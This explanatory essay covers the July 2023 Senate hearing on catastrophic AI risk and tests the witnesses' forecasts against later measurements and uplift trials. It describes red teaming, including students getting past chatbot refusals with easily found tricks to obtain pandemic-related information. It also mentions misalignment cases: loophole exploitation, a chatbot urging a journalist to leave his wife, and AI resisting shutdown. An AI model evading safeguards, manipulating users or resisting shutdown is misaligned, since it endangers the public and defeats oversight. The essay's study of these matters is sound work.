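# The July 2023 Senate Judiciary hearing on catastrophic AI risk and how to regulate it

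## The hearing, its witnesses and the terms they used

On 25 July 2023, the US Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law held a hearing titled "Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation". Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, was its senior minority member. The witnesses were Dario Amodei, who ran the AI company Anthropic, and two professors of computer science, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. All three thought that AI might come to threaten humanity as a whole, and each proposed laws to prevent it.

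The hearing ran from 3:07 to 5:22 p.m. in Room 226 of the Dirksen Senate Office Building, according to the printed record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). Five of the subcommittee's eleven members attended: Blumenthal, Hawley, Amy Klobuchar, Marsha Blackburn and Jon Ossoff, though the transcript records no remarks by Ossoff. The witnesses took an oath, gave short opening statements and answered questions in seven-minute rounds.

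The hearing record runs to 88 pages. It contains the transcript, followed by the three prepared statements (six pages from Amodei, fourteen from Bengio, twenty-one from Russell) and a Wall Street Journal article, submitted by Hawley, about Kenyan contractors who had screened violent and sexual text for ChatGPT. Blumenthal left the record open for two weeks so that senators could send written questions, but the contents list shows no questions or answers. Much of the reasoning appears only in the prepared statements, including Bengio's account of why a machine might resist being switched off.

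### The witnesses

Amodei was co-founder and chief executive of Anthropic, and had earlier worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Anthropic had released its newest model, Claude 2, to American users that same month. Axios (2023), previewing the hearing that morning, described the company as slow and careful about releasing products. Under questioning from Hawley, Amodei agreed that press reports of a $300 million investment by Google, for a stake of at least 10 percent, sounded "broadly correct", and added that Google controlled no board seats. Amodei was warning about a product he sold, and the rules he asked for would bind his competitors as well as himself. One can discount his testimony for his commercial interest, or give it extra weight because he was asking for limits on his own business.

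Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.*, asked why anyone who believed the risks were so severe would develop the technology at all, and gave three answers. First, the benefits, in medicine and energy for instance, would be profound if the risks could be limited. Second, if the United States gave the technology up, adversaries would have it instead. Third, the best defences against powerful AI often need powerful AI, so a company at the frontier is well placed to find them. An outsider would most want to check the third answer because it is also a reason for Anthropic to exist, though that doesn't make it wrong.

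Bengio was a professor at the University of Montreal and the founder and scientific director of Mila, a large academic AI institute in Quebec. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for deep learning, the method behind the new systems. He had pushed for open publication of software throughout his career, but he told the senators that companies should stop releasing the largest trained models to the public. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he counted himself among the experts surprised by the recent jump in capability.

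Russell had worked in AI for more than forty years, taught at the University of California, Berkeley, and directed the Center for Human-Compatible AI there. With Peter Norvig he wrote the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. He had spent the previous decade on what he called the problem of control, or how people keep power over machines more capable than themselves, and he had advised the European Union on its draft AI Act. Neither professor was selling an AI model, but both asked for much more money for safety research, which was Russell's own field.

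### The statement and the pledges

The subcommittee had held its first AI hearing on 16 May 2023, with testimony from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Amodei, Bengio and Russell signed it, along with many other researchers and the heads of other large AI companies.

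The sentence gives no probability or date for extinction, doesn't explain how it would happen, and proposes no remedy. That brevity probably helped to gather signatures from people who disagree about the rest, but it also gave legislators very little guidance. In their statements to the Senate, these three signatories each gave his own account of the mechanism and the remedy.

On Friday 21 July, four days before the hearing, seven companies made promises about AI safety at the White House. The law firm WilmerHale, in *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), counted eight commitments and listed the companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The first commitment was to red teaming, which means testing a system by trying to make it behave badly. The companies promised to use both internal and outside testers, and to examine misuse,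 harm to society and threats to national security, including biological and cyber attacks. Amodei told the senators that the companies had also promised to start watermarking AI-generated content, especially sound and images, so that software could recognise it. Some pledges called for third-party oversight, but Claims Journal (2023) pointed out that they did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

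Blumenthal praised the commitments and thanked the President for them, but called them "unspecific and unenforceable". They were unenforceable because no statute punished a company that broke one. By "unspecific", he was referring to a phrase in the official text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), in which the companies say that in designing their tests they will "give significant attention to" a list of dangers that begins with biological, chemical and radiological weapons. A company can keep that promise by examining the danger and then releasing the model whatever it finds. Russell objected to the same phrase in his written statement. Amodei, whose company had signed the commitments, wrote that legislation could go further by making the tests compulsory for all models and requiring models to pass them before release.

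Later in the afternoon, Blumenthal gave an example of what he meant by unspecific. Anthropic had worked for months with biosecurity experts to test its model. He understood from a conversation with Amodei that another company had basically used graduate students for the same task, and no legal duty prevented this.

President Biden himself called the pledges a promising step but said much work remained. Eight more companies joined in September, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the commitments as a bridge to government action. Blumenthal objected less to the pledges themselves than to the chance that Congress would not go beyond them.

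### How a language model comes about

Most of the technical talk at the hearing concerned large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. Russell (2023) explained how they work in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*. A language model describes how likely a sequence of words is, so it can predict the next word. The simplest useful version counts pairs of words in a large body of text. It estimates the chance that "birthday" follows "happy" by dividing the number of times "happy birthday" occurs by the number of times "happy" occurs. Text generated this way hardly resembles English. A model that uses the three preceding words writes fairly grammatical sentences that wander off the subject. The version of ChatGPT that Russell described used about 3,000 preceding words.

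Counting doesn't work at that length, because almost no 3,000-word passage occurs twice. Developers instead use a neural network, a very large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Russell said that ChatGPT had 175 billion of these numbers and was trained on several hundred billion words of text. The network makes predictions on that text, and the training procedure repeatedly adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the predictions, until they are good. Programmers don't write in rules of grammar or facts about chemistry, so whatever the model has learned of either is somewhere in the numbers.

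Those learned numbers are the model's weights, and they are what matters for the law, because anyone who has a copy can run the model and alter it. Training a large model might cost a hundred million dollars, but Bengio told the senators that someone who downloads a finished one can retune it for a new purpose, such as trolling, for very little money. A model whose weights anyone may download is called "open-weight", though the witnesses mostly said "open source".

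Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. It comes from specialised chips, and several of the witnesses' proposals depend on the fact that these chips are expensive and countable. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and in 2023 only a handful of companies could afford to train one.

A network trained only to continue text will continue any text, including a request for help with a poison. Russell described two further stages that turn it into a usable assistant. In the first, the model learns to answer questions politely from thousands of conversations between paid people, one of whom plays the machine. In the second, people rank possible answers for accuracy, manners and avoidance of improper topics. The system learns a measure of quality from the rankings and uses it to improve its behaviour. Engineers call this reinforcement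 learning from human feedback. Anthropic used a related method, constitutional AI, in which the model judges its own draft answers against a set of written principles. Russell judged that such training makes dangerous answers rarer but does not eliminate them, and Amodei said repeatedly that his company's methods were not yet perfect.

Red teaming matters so much in this field because an engineer can inspect all 175 billion of a model's numbers and still not know what it will do. Nobody can yet tell from the numbers why a model behaves as it does. Testers therefore question the model and try to provoke the behaviour they fear. If they succeed, they know the model is capable of it, but failure may only mean that they asked the wrong questions. Amodei conceded that it was hard to discover everything a model could do without first releasing it widely.

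Misalignment is a gap between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users intend. Bengio explained it to the senators by comparing giving an AI system a goal to writing a contract with another company. The contract cannot cover every circumstance, so the contractor can follow its letter and still defeat its purpose. Bengio added that the contractor may understand what the client wanted and exploit the loophole anyway. A more intelligent system therefore will not necessarily behave better. Bengio saw small cases of misalignment already, such as a chatbot that insults its user.

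Russell called the same difficulty the King Midas problem, after the king who got exactly what he asked for, and he thought that language models made it worse. The designers of older systems at least knew which objective they had put in. People write to persuade, sell and seduce, and a language model that learns to imitate their writing may absorb such aims without anyone being able to find out which. Russell offered this as a possibility. His main evidence, which is suggestive at best, was a single well-known conversation in which Microsoft's chatbot kept urging a journalist to leave his wife.

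### Amodei's three classes of risk

Amodei sorted the dangers by when he expected them to arrive. The short-term risks, from systems already in use or about to be, were bias, invasions of privacy, copyright infringement, factual errors and propaganda. The medium-term risks were two to three years off. By then, he expected, AI might be good enough at science and engineering for people to misuse it for large-scale destruction, above all in biology, where Anthropic had just finished a six-month study with outside experts. The same AI skills could shift the balance of power between nations. The long-term risks would come with autonomy. The systems of 2023 mostly just conversed, but later ones would act in the world by themselves and might be hard to control. Amodei counted existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's future, as the most extreme of these. He left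 some harms, such as unemployment, out of the three categories because they would take a different form in each period.

The classes are divided by time, but they also differ by cause. The medium-term danger is mainly that people with bad intentions will misuse capable AI systems, while the long-term danger comes increasingly from the systems themselves. Bengio classified risks by cause, separating deliberate misuse, accidents and loss of control (a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system), and he wrote that loss of control could emerge in as little as a few years. Russell listed help with biological weapons among the risks of existing systems. So the witnesses agreed fairly well about what could go wrong, but less about the order in which it would happen.

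Amodei thought the long-term risks were "at least potentially real" but too abstract and distant to legislate for directly. He suggested that lawmakers deal with nearer dangers first and treat them as practice, so he spent almost all of his opening statement on medium-term risks. He placed these two to three years away, between mid-2025 and mid-2026. He said only that fully autonomous systems were further off than that, though perhaps not by much.

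## How fast the witnesses said AI was advancing

Amodei based his estimate of two to three years on the speed of AI progress, which he called the single most important thing to understand about AI. He wrote that in 2021 people thought it absurd that an AI system might tell a good joke, but by 2023 chatbots did so frequently. He also thought the progress was predictable. At OpenAI in 2018, he had been among the first researchers to document a smooth, rapid trend, and he had seen that trend continue many times since.

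### Amodei's formula

Amodei wrote that one can roughly measure the "power or intelligence" of an AI system by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, their speed, and the effectiveness of the training algorithms. He said the number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year.

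When quantities multiply, so do their growth rates. Doubling every two years means growing by a factor of 1.41 (the square root of two) each year. The slowest combination of his rates is therefore 2 × 1.41 × 2, or about 5.7 times a year, and the fastest is 5 × 2 × 2, or 20 times a year. Amodei asked legislators to set policy for the technology of two to three years ahead, and over that period the rates compound as follows:

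| Factor | One year | Two years | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 2–5x | 4–25x | 8–125x |
| Speed of each chip | 1.4–2x | 2–4x | 2.8–8x |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 2x | 4x | 8x |
| Product | 5.7–20x | 32–400x | 181–8,000x |

That is a wide range for a trend he called predictable. After three years, the top of the range is 44 times the bottom. Most of the gap comes from the number of chips, which depends on how much companies are willing to spend.

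In his written statement, Russell cited the investor Ian Hogarth, who reported that compute budgets for the largest machine-learning projects had grown 100-million-fold since 2012. That is about 5.3-fold a year over eleven years. Amodei's rates for the number and speed of chips combine to give 2.8-fold to 10-fold growth a year, so the two accounts agree.

### Compute and intelligence

Researchers call the product in Amodei's formula effective training compute. The number of chips times their speed gives the amount of calculation available for training. The word "effective" accounts for the algorithms, so a method that reaches the same result with half the calculation counts as a doubling. Effective compute measures what goes into a model. Amodei can hardly have meant his sentence literally, because it would make a model with 400 times the effective compute 400 times as intelligent, and there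 is no unit for measuring intelligence.

Amodei's argument requires only two weaker assumptions, that models reliably improve as effective compute grows and that particular skills arrive roughly when the general trend suggests. Steady average improvement doesn't guarantee the second, because a model can improve at most things and remain stuck on one step of a difficult task. His forecast about biology depended on both assumptions.

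The formula also leaves out the amount and variety of the data, which Bengio included when he gave the senators a similar list of what determines a system's "raw intellectual power". Russell pointed to reports that developers were running out of high-quality text. If they were, adding chips would improve systems less than before. Another omission is the computation a finished model does while answering, which became an important source of improvement after 2023.

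### Later measurements

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, has measured the inputs. *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year* (2024), by its researchers Sevilla and Roldán, covers 2010 to May 2024. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Ho and colleagues, estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. That is a gain of about 2.8 times a year, somewhat faster than Amodei's doubling. Multiplying that by the four- to fivefold annual growth in training compute gives 11 to 14 times a year, well within his 5.7 to 20.

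Amodei described the inputs well. But most of the data behind these figures come from before the hearing, so they support his account of the past more than his forecast. The figures are also estimates, since companies often keep the size of their training runs secret.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, one measure of what AI models can do, combines results from many tests into a single score. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives 125.8 for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time of the hearing, and 150 for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In September 2026, Epoch AI scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 167. Epoch found that the best score rose about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before, and put the recent pace at 14 or 15 points a year.

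METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, instead measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long skilled people take to do the same tasks, which are mostly in software. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated this length at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, a 61-fold increase in 29 months. The length has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. In May 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found a doubling time of 4.2 months using METR's stricter measure, which requires 80 percent success.

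METR's figures have known weaknesses. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. In May, METR could say only that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached "at least" 16 hours, and it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. A model that succeeds half the time on well-specified tasks may also be much less useful in an office.

METR and Epoch measure largely the same models, but ability multiplies every year on METR's scale and rises by a fairly steady number of points on Epoch's, so the pace of AI has no single number. Epoch's steady rise is what one would expect if each multiplication of the inputs added a similar amount of ability. Amodei's growth rates hold up, but his claim that their product measures intelligence can't be checked, because the answer depends on the scale one picks. His warning required models to keep improving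 quickly for two or three years, and they did on both scales.

### How long the trend can last

Amodei said that the factors behind the trend were not likely to slow down "anytime soon", which is hard to assess because he gave no date. But his upper rate, a fivefold yearly increase in chips, could not last long, whatever happened to the technology. If the price of using a chip stayed the same, that rate would raise the cost of training a large model from Bengio's figure of $100 million to $12.5 billion after three years and $1.6 trillion after six. Doubling the number of chips each year would raise it to only $6.4 billion after six years.

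Sceptics of extrapolation were still making a version of this point in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord, discussing his series on AI and compute, expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+". That forecast can't be tested yet, and accepting it doesn't require doubting the earlier progress. At the hearing, Russell held something close to a stronger objection, that more of the same inputs will never produce general intelligence, however long the funding lasts.

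### Russell's missing pieces

Russell defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as machines that match or exceed human abilities in every relevant dimension. He told the senators that language models were not AGI but a piece of the puzzle, and that researchers did not yet know the shape of the piece. Experts disagreed even about existing models. A Microsoft team that had tested GPT-4 for months reported "sparks" of general intelligence, while other researchers called such systems "stochastic parrots". Russell compared language models to a page from a book, which displays intelligent words without being intelligent. He wrote that the models did more than the page, but nobody knew how much more.

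He thought that more data and computing power were unlikely to lead to AGI by themselves. He wrote that nobody had even the beginning of an idea of how a language model could do something similar to LIGO, the observatory that built on centuries of physics to detect gravitational waves from over a billion light years away. He thought AGI still needed several breakthroughs, including systems with a consistent internal model of the world, learning that accumulates, and a way to plan and manage activity over long periods.

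Russell also listed specific weaknesses, which are easier to check. He said language models had no memory beyond the text they were given. They could not deliberate for long, because each input passed through a fixed number of layers of calculation before the output. They had trouble with complex plans and could not reliably add long numbers, despite being trained on millions of examples.

That was a fair description in 2023, but parts of it soon went out of date. From late 2024, companies sold models that write out their working at length before they answer. The model runs the text through its layers again for each new word, so it can deliberate for much longer without having more layers. It can also write down the digits it carries in a sum. METR's results show models completing software tasks that take a person hours, which requires at least some planning. Russell had warned against complacency,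 writing that many groups were trying to get round the weaknesses.

His broader claim about scaling is much harder to judge. Companies added computing power and changed their methods at the same time, so nobody tested scaling the 2023 designs alone. Even if AGI arrived tomorrow, people could still disagree about whether scaling or a breakthrough had produced it.

Russell did not find it reassuring that AGI still needed undiscovered ideas. In a speech in September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of drawing power from the atom as "moonshine". The next day, Leo Szilard read about the speech and invented the nuclear chain reaction. One case can't show how often breakthroughs come that quickly, but it does show why we should have little confidence in any date for AGI, early or late, that depends on an undiscovered idea.

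He expected the search to continue because success would be so valuable. He reasoned that general-purpose AI could do everything people do at much lower cost, and so could raise everyone on Earth to a respectable standard of living. That would take roughly a tenfold increase in world output, and he put the present value of the increase at about $14 quadrillion. Present value is the sum of future income, with later years counted for less. At a discount rate of 5 percent, an extra $700 trillion a year forever has a present value of $14 quadrillion.

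The $14 quadrillion figure assumes that the technology works, that people control it and that the gains reach everyone, so it is not a forecast. A different discount rate would change it by quadrillions. Russell used the figure to explain the investment in AI. He called the prize a magnet that pulls harder as the goal gets closer, and even enormous spending is tiny compared with $14 quadrillion. That would help explain why the number of chips in Amodei's formula kept growing, though investors need only expect a small part of it.

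### Bengio's dates for human-level AI

Of the three witnesses, Bengio gave the most explicit timeline. He used "human-level AI" to mean systems comparable to or stronger than people on most cognitive tasks, a slightly easier standard than Russell's. He had previously thought it was a few decades to a century away, but by the hearing he put it at a few years to a couple of decades, or roughly 2026 to 2043. He was most worried about it arriving within five years, because scientists and governments would probably need much longer to prepare.

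Bengio changed his mind because of ChatGPT and its rivals. The method behind them was not revolutionary, but combining it with huge amounts of data and compute had produced a jump in ability he had not expected. It had become hard to tell in a text chat whether one was talking to a person, a milestone Alan Turing proposed in 1950. Bengio thought researchers had mostly worked out the principles of intuitive intelligence but still lacked parts of reasoning. Based on his own research, he thought a breakthrough on those parts might be close.

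He also expected machines to pass the human level soon after reaching it. He drew on Geoffrey Hinton's argument that digital computers have advantages over brains. Connected machines can learn from many sources at once, and people can copy a program exactly, while brains age and die. ChatGPT had trained in months on text that would take a person tens of thousands of lifetimes to read. These are good reasons to expect a short gap between human-level and superhuman AI, but they don't show when AI will reach the human level.

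According to the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript, Blumenthal told the witnesses he thought they all agreed that superhuman AI was "perhaps just a couple of years away". Bengio corrected him, saying there was a lot of uncertainty and it could take a few years or a couple of decades, because research is impossible to predict.

Bengio's written statement supported his dates by attributing them to the two men who shared his Turing Award. The attribution is accurate for Hinton, one of the two. Russell quoted Hinton as having once thought such AI was 30 to 50 years away or more, and gave Hinton's new estimate as 5 to 20 years.

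The claim is at best half right for Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away* (Castellanos, 2017) reported that in April 2017 he thought researchers were still decades from matching human intelligence. He spoke to the BBC in June 2023, the month before the hearing. *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) covered his dismissal of the existential threat on 15 June, and Digital Trends reported him as saying that AI would surpass people, but that it would take years if not decades. That timeline overlaps with the far end of Bengio's range and might be a small revision of LeCun's 2017 view.

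In a post of 3 December 2023, quoted by DailyAI, LeCun wrote that human-level AI was "clearly not" coming in the next five years. Bengio reported that LeCun thought some aspects of reasoning were missing, but LeCun himself described a much larger gap. According to Citi Newsroom, he said that researchers were missing "something really big" even to reach the intelligence of a dog. In his opening statement at the hearing, Bengio named neither colleague and spoke only of "many top AI researchers".

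In late 2026 it was still too early to judge Bengio's estimate, since his range had about seventeen years left to run. LeCun's five years end in December 2028. Other forecasts remained far apart. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind put human-level AI five to ten years away, well inside Bengio's range (Fortune, 2026). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) gave its median expert's date for AGI as 2050, assuming AGI arrives this century. Its definition was demanding, requiring AI to be better than nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

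LeCun still said at Davos that training language models would "never" produce human-level intelligence, and that machines must learn from the real world to predict the consequences of their actions. His new venture was building such systems from video, so he too had a commercial interest in his forecast. Rising scores don't refute him, because he never denied that language models would improve. But the leading models of 2026 already learned from images and from trial and error as well as text, so even a human-level system might not settle who was right.

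## The warning that AI could help people make biological weapons

In his opening statement, Amodei stressed the danger of the misuse of biology. His forecast about it was the most specific of the hearing and had the earliest deadline, July 2026.

### Amodei's argument

Amodei told the senators that some steps in using biology to cause harm require knowledge that people can't find on Google or in textbooks and that only highly specialised experts have. He said this was one of the things that "currently keeps us safe from attacks".

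Anthropic and a group of outside biosecurity experts studied whether AI could supply the knowledge needed to make biological weapons. After six months they concluded that the models of 2023 could fill in some of the harder steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei saw a substantial risk that, if models kept improving at their recent pace, they would fill in all the missing pieces within two to three years, giving many more people the technical ability to carry out a large biological attack. He suspected that AI might help in the same way with cyber, chemical and nuclear attacks, but the study was about biology.

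An AI model's errors protect people more than one might expect, because an attacker needs many correct answers and the chance of getting them all falls quickly as the number grows. Suppose a project depends on twenty answers and the attacker can't spot a wrong one. A model that is right 90 percent of the time will get all twenty right only 12 percent of the time. At 99 percent accuracy, that rises to 82 percent. These numbers are invented, and in practice errors are not independent and attackers can spot some of them. But the example shows how a modest gain in accuracy could turn a nearly useless assistant into a dangerous one. The argument is weakest in assuming that models will improve at every step, because one step at which they stay bad could be enough to stop the whole project.

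Amodei stated his conclusion more strongly at some times than at others. In writing, he said the risk would arise if nobody put appropriate guardrails in place, but he left out that condition in his opening statement. Later, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript, he told Blumenthal that the biological risks were "likely to come in 2 to 3 years", which is a stronger claim than saying there is a substantial risk. Near the end, when Hawley asked each witness for one or two recommendations, Amodei repeated his call for testing. He added that, to focus people's minds, he would target "2025, 2026, maybe even some chance of 2024", and that without restraints on AI systems by then "we're going to have a really bad time". He may have meant the dates as a deadline for the law or as a forecast of the danger. The written version is the fairest one to assess, since he had time to choose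 the words.

### The evidence from Anthropic's study

The senators could not check any of this themselves. In his prepared statement, Amodei described the findings only at "a very coarse level of detail" and offered a private briefing to any senator who wanted one. He said Anthropic had already briefed government officials and private research institutes, and that all of them found the results disquieting. Their reaction is some evidence, since some of them presumably knew the field, but we can learn very little about the model from it.

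Anthropic published a longer account, *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), the day after the hearing. It reports that the company spent more than 150 hours with the experts over the six months. They began by working out what kind of information would be dangerous and how accurate it would have to be. The experts then questioned the model through a private interface that lacked the monitoring tools of the public version. They also learned to jailbreak the model, or get it to answer questions it is supposed to refuse. In most of the areas they studied, the model seldom produced detailed, accurate knowledge at an expert's level, but in some it did so often. Larger models seemed more capable.

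Anthropic called the details highly sensitive and published neither the questions nor the scores. That is reasonable, since a list of the dangerous questions a model answers well would help an attacker. But Amodei called his forecast a straightforward extrapolation, which requires at least two measurements, and outsiders saw none.

The study also did not measure uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI system than without it. Anthropic believed that a model without safeguards could speed up a bad actor who otherwise had only the internet, and could make some previously impossible tasks possible. It judged both effects "likely small today, but growing relatively fast". When Amodei testified, Anthropic had only expert judgement to support this estimate. It listed a comparison between its models and a search engine among the experiments it still wanted to run.

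It reported that changes to training reduced the number of harmful answers, and that classifiers (separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model replies) made it harder to collect the many accurate answers an attack would require. Amodei's forecast therefore described what would happen if companies did not use such measures, which his company had already begun to use.

Casagrande (2023) gave more detail about the testing in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*, for a Senate forum on AI in December 2023. Anthropic had asked his biosecurity firm to red-team its models. His staff wrote several dozen questions about gaps in knowledge that an attacker would have to fill. They asked each one at least ten times, because a language model gives different answers to the same question. The models answered almost all the questions accurately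 at least sometimes, and some critical ones nearly always. A model that is only sometimes right helps an expert far more than a novice, because the expert can recognise the accurate answers.

Casagrande also provided the closest thing to public evidence of how the risk was changing over time. His team and the developers asked more than a dozen questions 10,000 times of versions that simulated models from several months or a year earlier, and those versions did significantly worse. He thought that a study done a year earlier would probably have found little risk, and that a year later, models that could truly aid misuse might already be available. But he accepted that red teaming could not show whether the knowledge was enough to enable an attack, or whether a model supplied it better than a search engine or a library.

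### The classroom exercise at MIT

Bengio and Russell instead cited a published paper, *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023), which described an exercise in a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. "Dual-use" means usable for good or for harm. Three groups of three or four people, none with graduate training in science, had one hour to find out whether chatbots would help a non-expert cause a pandemic. The chatbots named dangerous agents, explained in outline how someone might obtain them, and gave advice for people who lacked the skills. One group met no refusals, and the other two got around occasional refusals with tricks that were easy to find online.

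Russell called the result disturbing and quoted the paper at length. Bengio mentioned it in half a sentence, as an example of how easily non-experts could use a chatbot for malicious purposes. He expected AI to let a much broader range of people do dangerous research.

Soice and colleagues described their work as a qualitative classroom exercise rather than a rigorous experiment. All three groups used chatbots, so the exercise could not show how far a group with only a search engine would have got in the same hour. The participants had already heard experts discuss deliberate pandemics, and they only gathered information. Soice and colleagues acknowledged that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through causing a pandemic, and they judged none of the suggested agents especially likely to cause one. They attributed this mainly to gaps in public knowledge about which agents would work,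 and little to the chatbots' safeguards.

The exercise is therefore good evidence about safeguards but weak evidence about uplift. Amateurs got past the companies' training in under an hour, which is worrying even without a comparison group. Soice and colleagues proposed leaving the most dangerous publications out of the training data, so that a model would lack the knowledge instead of withholding it. They estimated that this would exclude less than 1 percent of the papers in PubMed, a large index of biomedical research. A model with internet access could still look the papers up.

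Russell's second example was a drug-discovery system that its users had repurposed to propose toxic molecules. It produced 40,000 candidates in under six hours. Because the system was a specialist tool, the example is better evidence of what experts might do with AI than of whether AI would let many more people do the same.

### Early trials on paper

To measure uplift, researchers need to give the same task to people with AI and people without it. RAND, a research institute whose chief executive had raised similar concerns before the Senate in March 2023, ran an early comparison with Gryphon's help. Teams of similar experience planned an attack on paper, some with a leading language model and some with only the internet. Casagrande said that, in preliminary results, the teams with a model did significantly better on the operational side of their plans but not on the science. He warned that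 there were few teams and that many of the researchers were unfamiliar with language models. RAND's final report, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were.

OpenAI published a larger trial the same month, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (Patwardhan and colleagues, 2024). The 100 participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. The model raised average accuracy on a ten-point scale by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 points for the students. Neither gain was statistically significant.

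By early 2025 there were signs of a larger effect. Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk* reports a small controlled study, from around the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in which novices with the company's latest model did somewhat better than novices without it. But even the best plan from a participant with the model contained critical mistakes that would have made it fail, and the outside experts who tested the model were divided. This makes it very unlikely that models had supplied all the missing pieces by the end of 2024, the earliest of Amodei's dates.

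### The laboratory trial of 2025

Plans on paper leave out the practical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the largest public trial to test novices in a real laboratory. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had no more than two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they spent four hours each weekday in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

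The participants worked alone on five tasks, three of which formed the core sequence of a dual-use procedure. None of the tasks required a dangerous agent. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to use. Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. The other 76 had the internet without AI tools. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

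Almost nobody finished. Four people with AI completed the core sequence, against five without it:

| Share completing the core sequence | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed in planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The trial is too weak to establish that AI didn't help. So few people finished that Hong and colleagues had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The forecasters had expected AI to multiply the success rate by 2.25. That is within the trial's 95 percent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so they could still be right about the size of the effect, though they were clearly wrong about how many people would succeed.

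Other results suggest a modest benefit. The AI group did better at four of the five tasks. At one of the core tasks, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the gap on that task was wider and statistically significant. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

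The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, helped pay for the trial. It had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design. Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome in advance and warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case, which lessens the concern that a funder might have wanted a reassuring answer.

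### Whether knowledge is the obstacle

Some critics of the biological warning argue that a lack of information is not what stops people from making weapons. Laboratory work depends heavily on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and by watching others, and find hard to put into words. On this view, someone could get every relevant paper from a chatbot and would still fail in the laboratory. The critics can also point to the materials, equipment and premises that an attacker would need.

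The trial partly supports them. Hong and colleagues note that leading models outperform experts on written tests of laboratory planning and troubleshooting, but using these models did not make novices competent technicians. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to do something. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI came to see it as less helpful, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped them. People who used AI more did no better on the one task where Hong and colleagues could test this.

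But the results across tasks fit the critics' theory badly. The designers had expected one core task to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a teacher. More than half of the novices managed it without AI, and this was the task at which AI helped most. The AI group did worse at a task that required precise technical details, because the models often got the details wrong. If tacit knowledge were the whole problem, we would expect the opposite. Supplying correct information is also what newer models are most likely to get better at. Five people completed the core sequence in eight weeks with neither a teacher nor AI. Tacit knowledge is a serious obstacle, but a novice with a well-equipped laboratory can sometimes get past it.

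The critics have a stronger case about the laboratory. Hong and colleagues supplied the premises, equipment and materials, and they did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into a complete project. An attacker would have to obtain those resources and carry out the whole project in secret. No trial has tested how much AI helps with this, and it would be hard to design one that an ethics board would approve.

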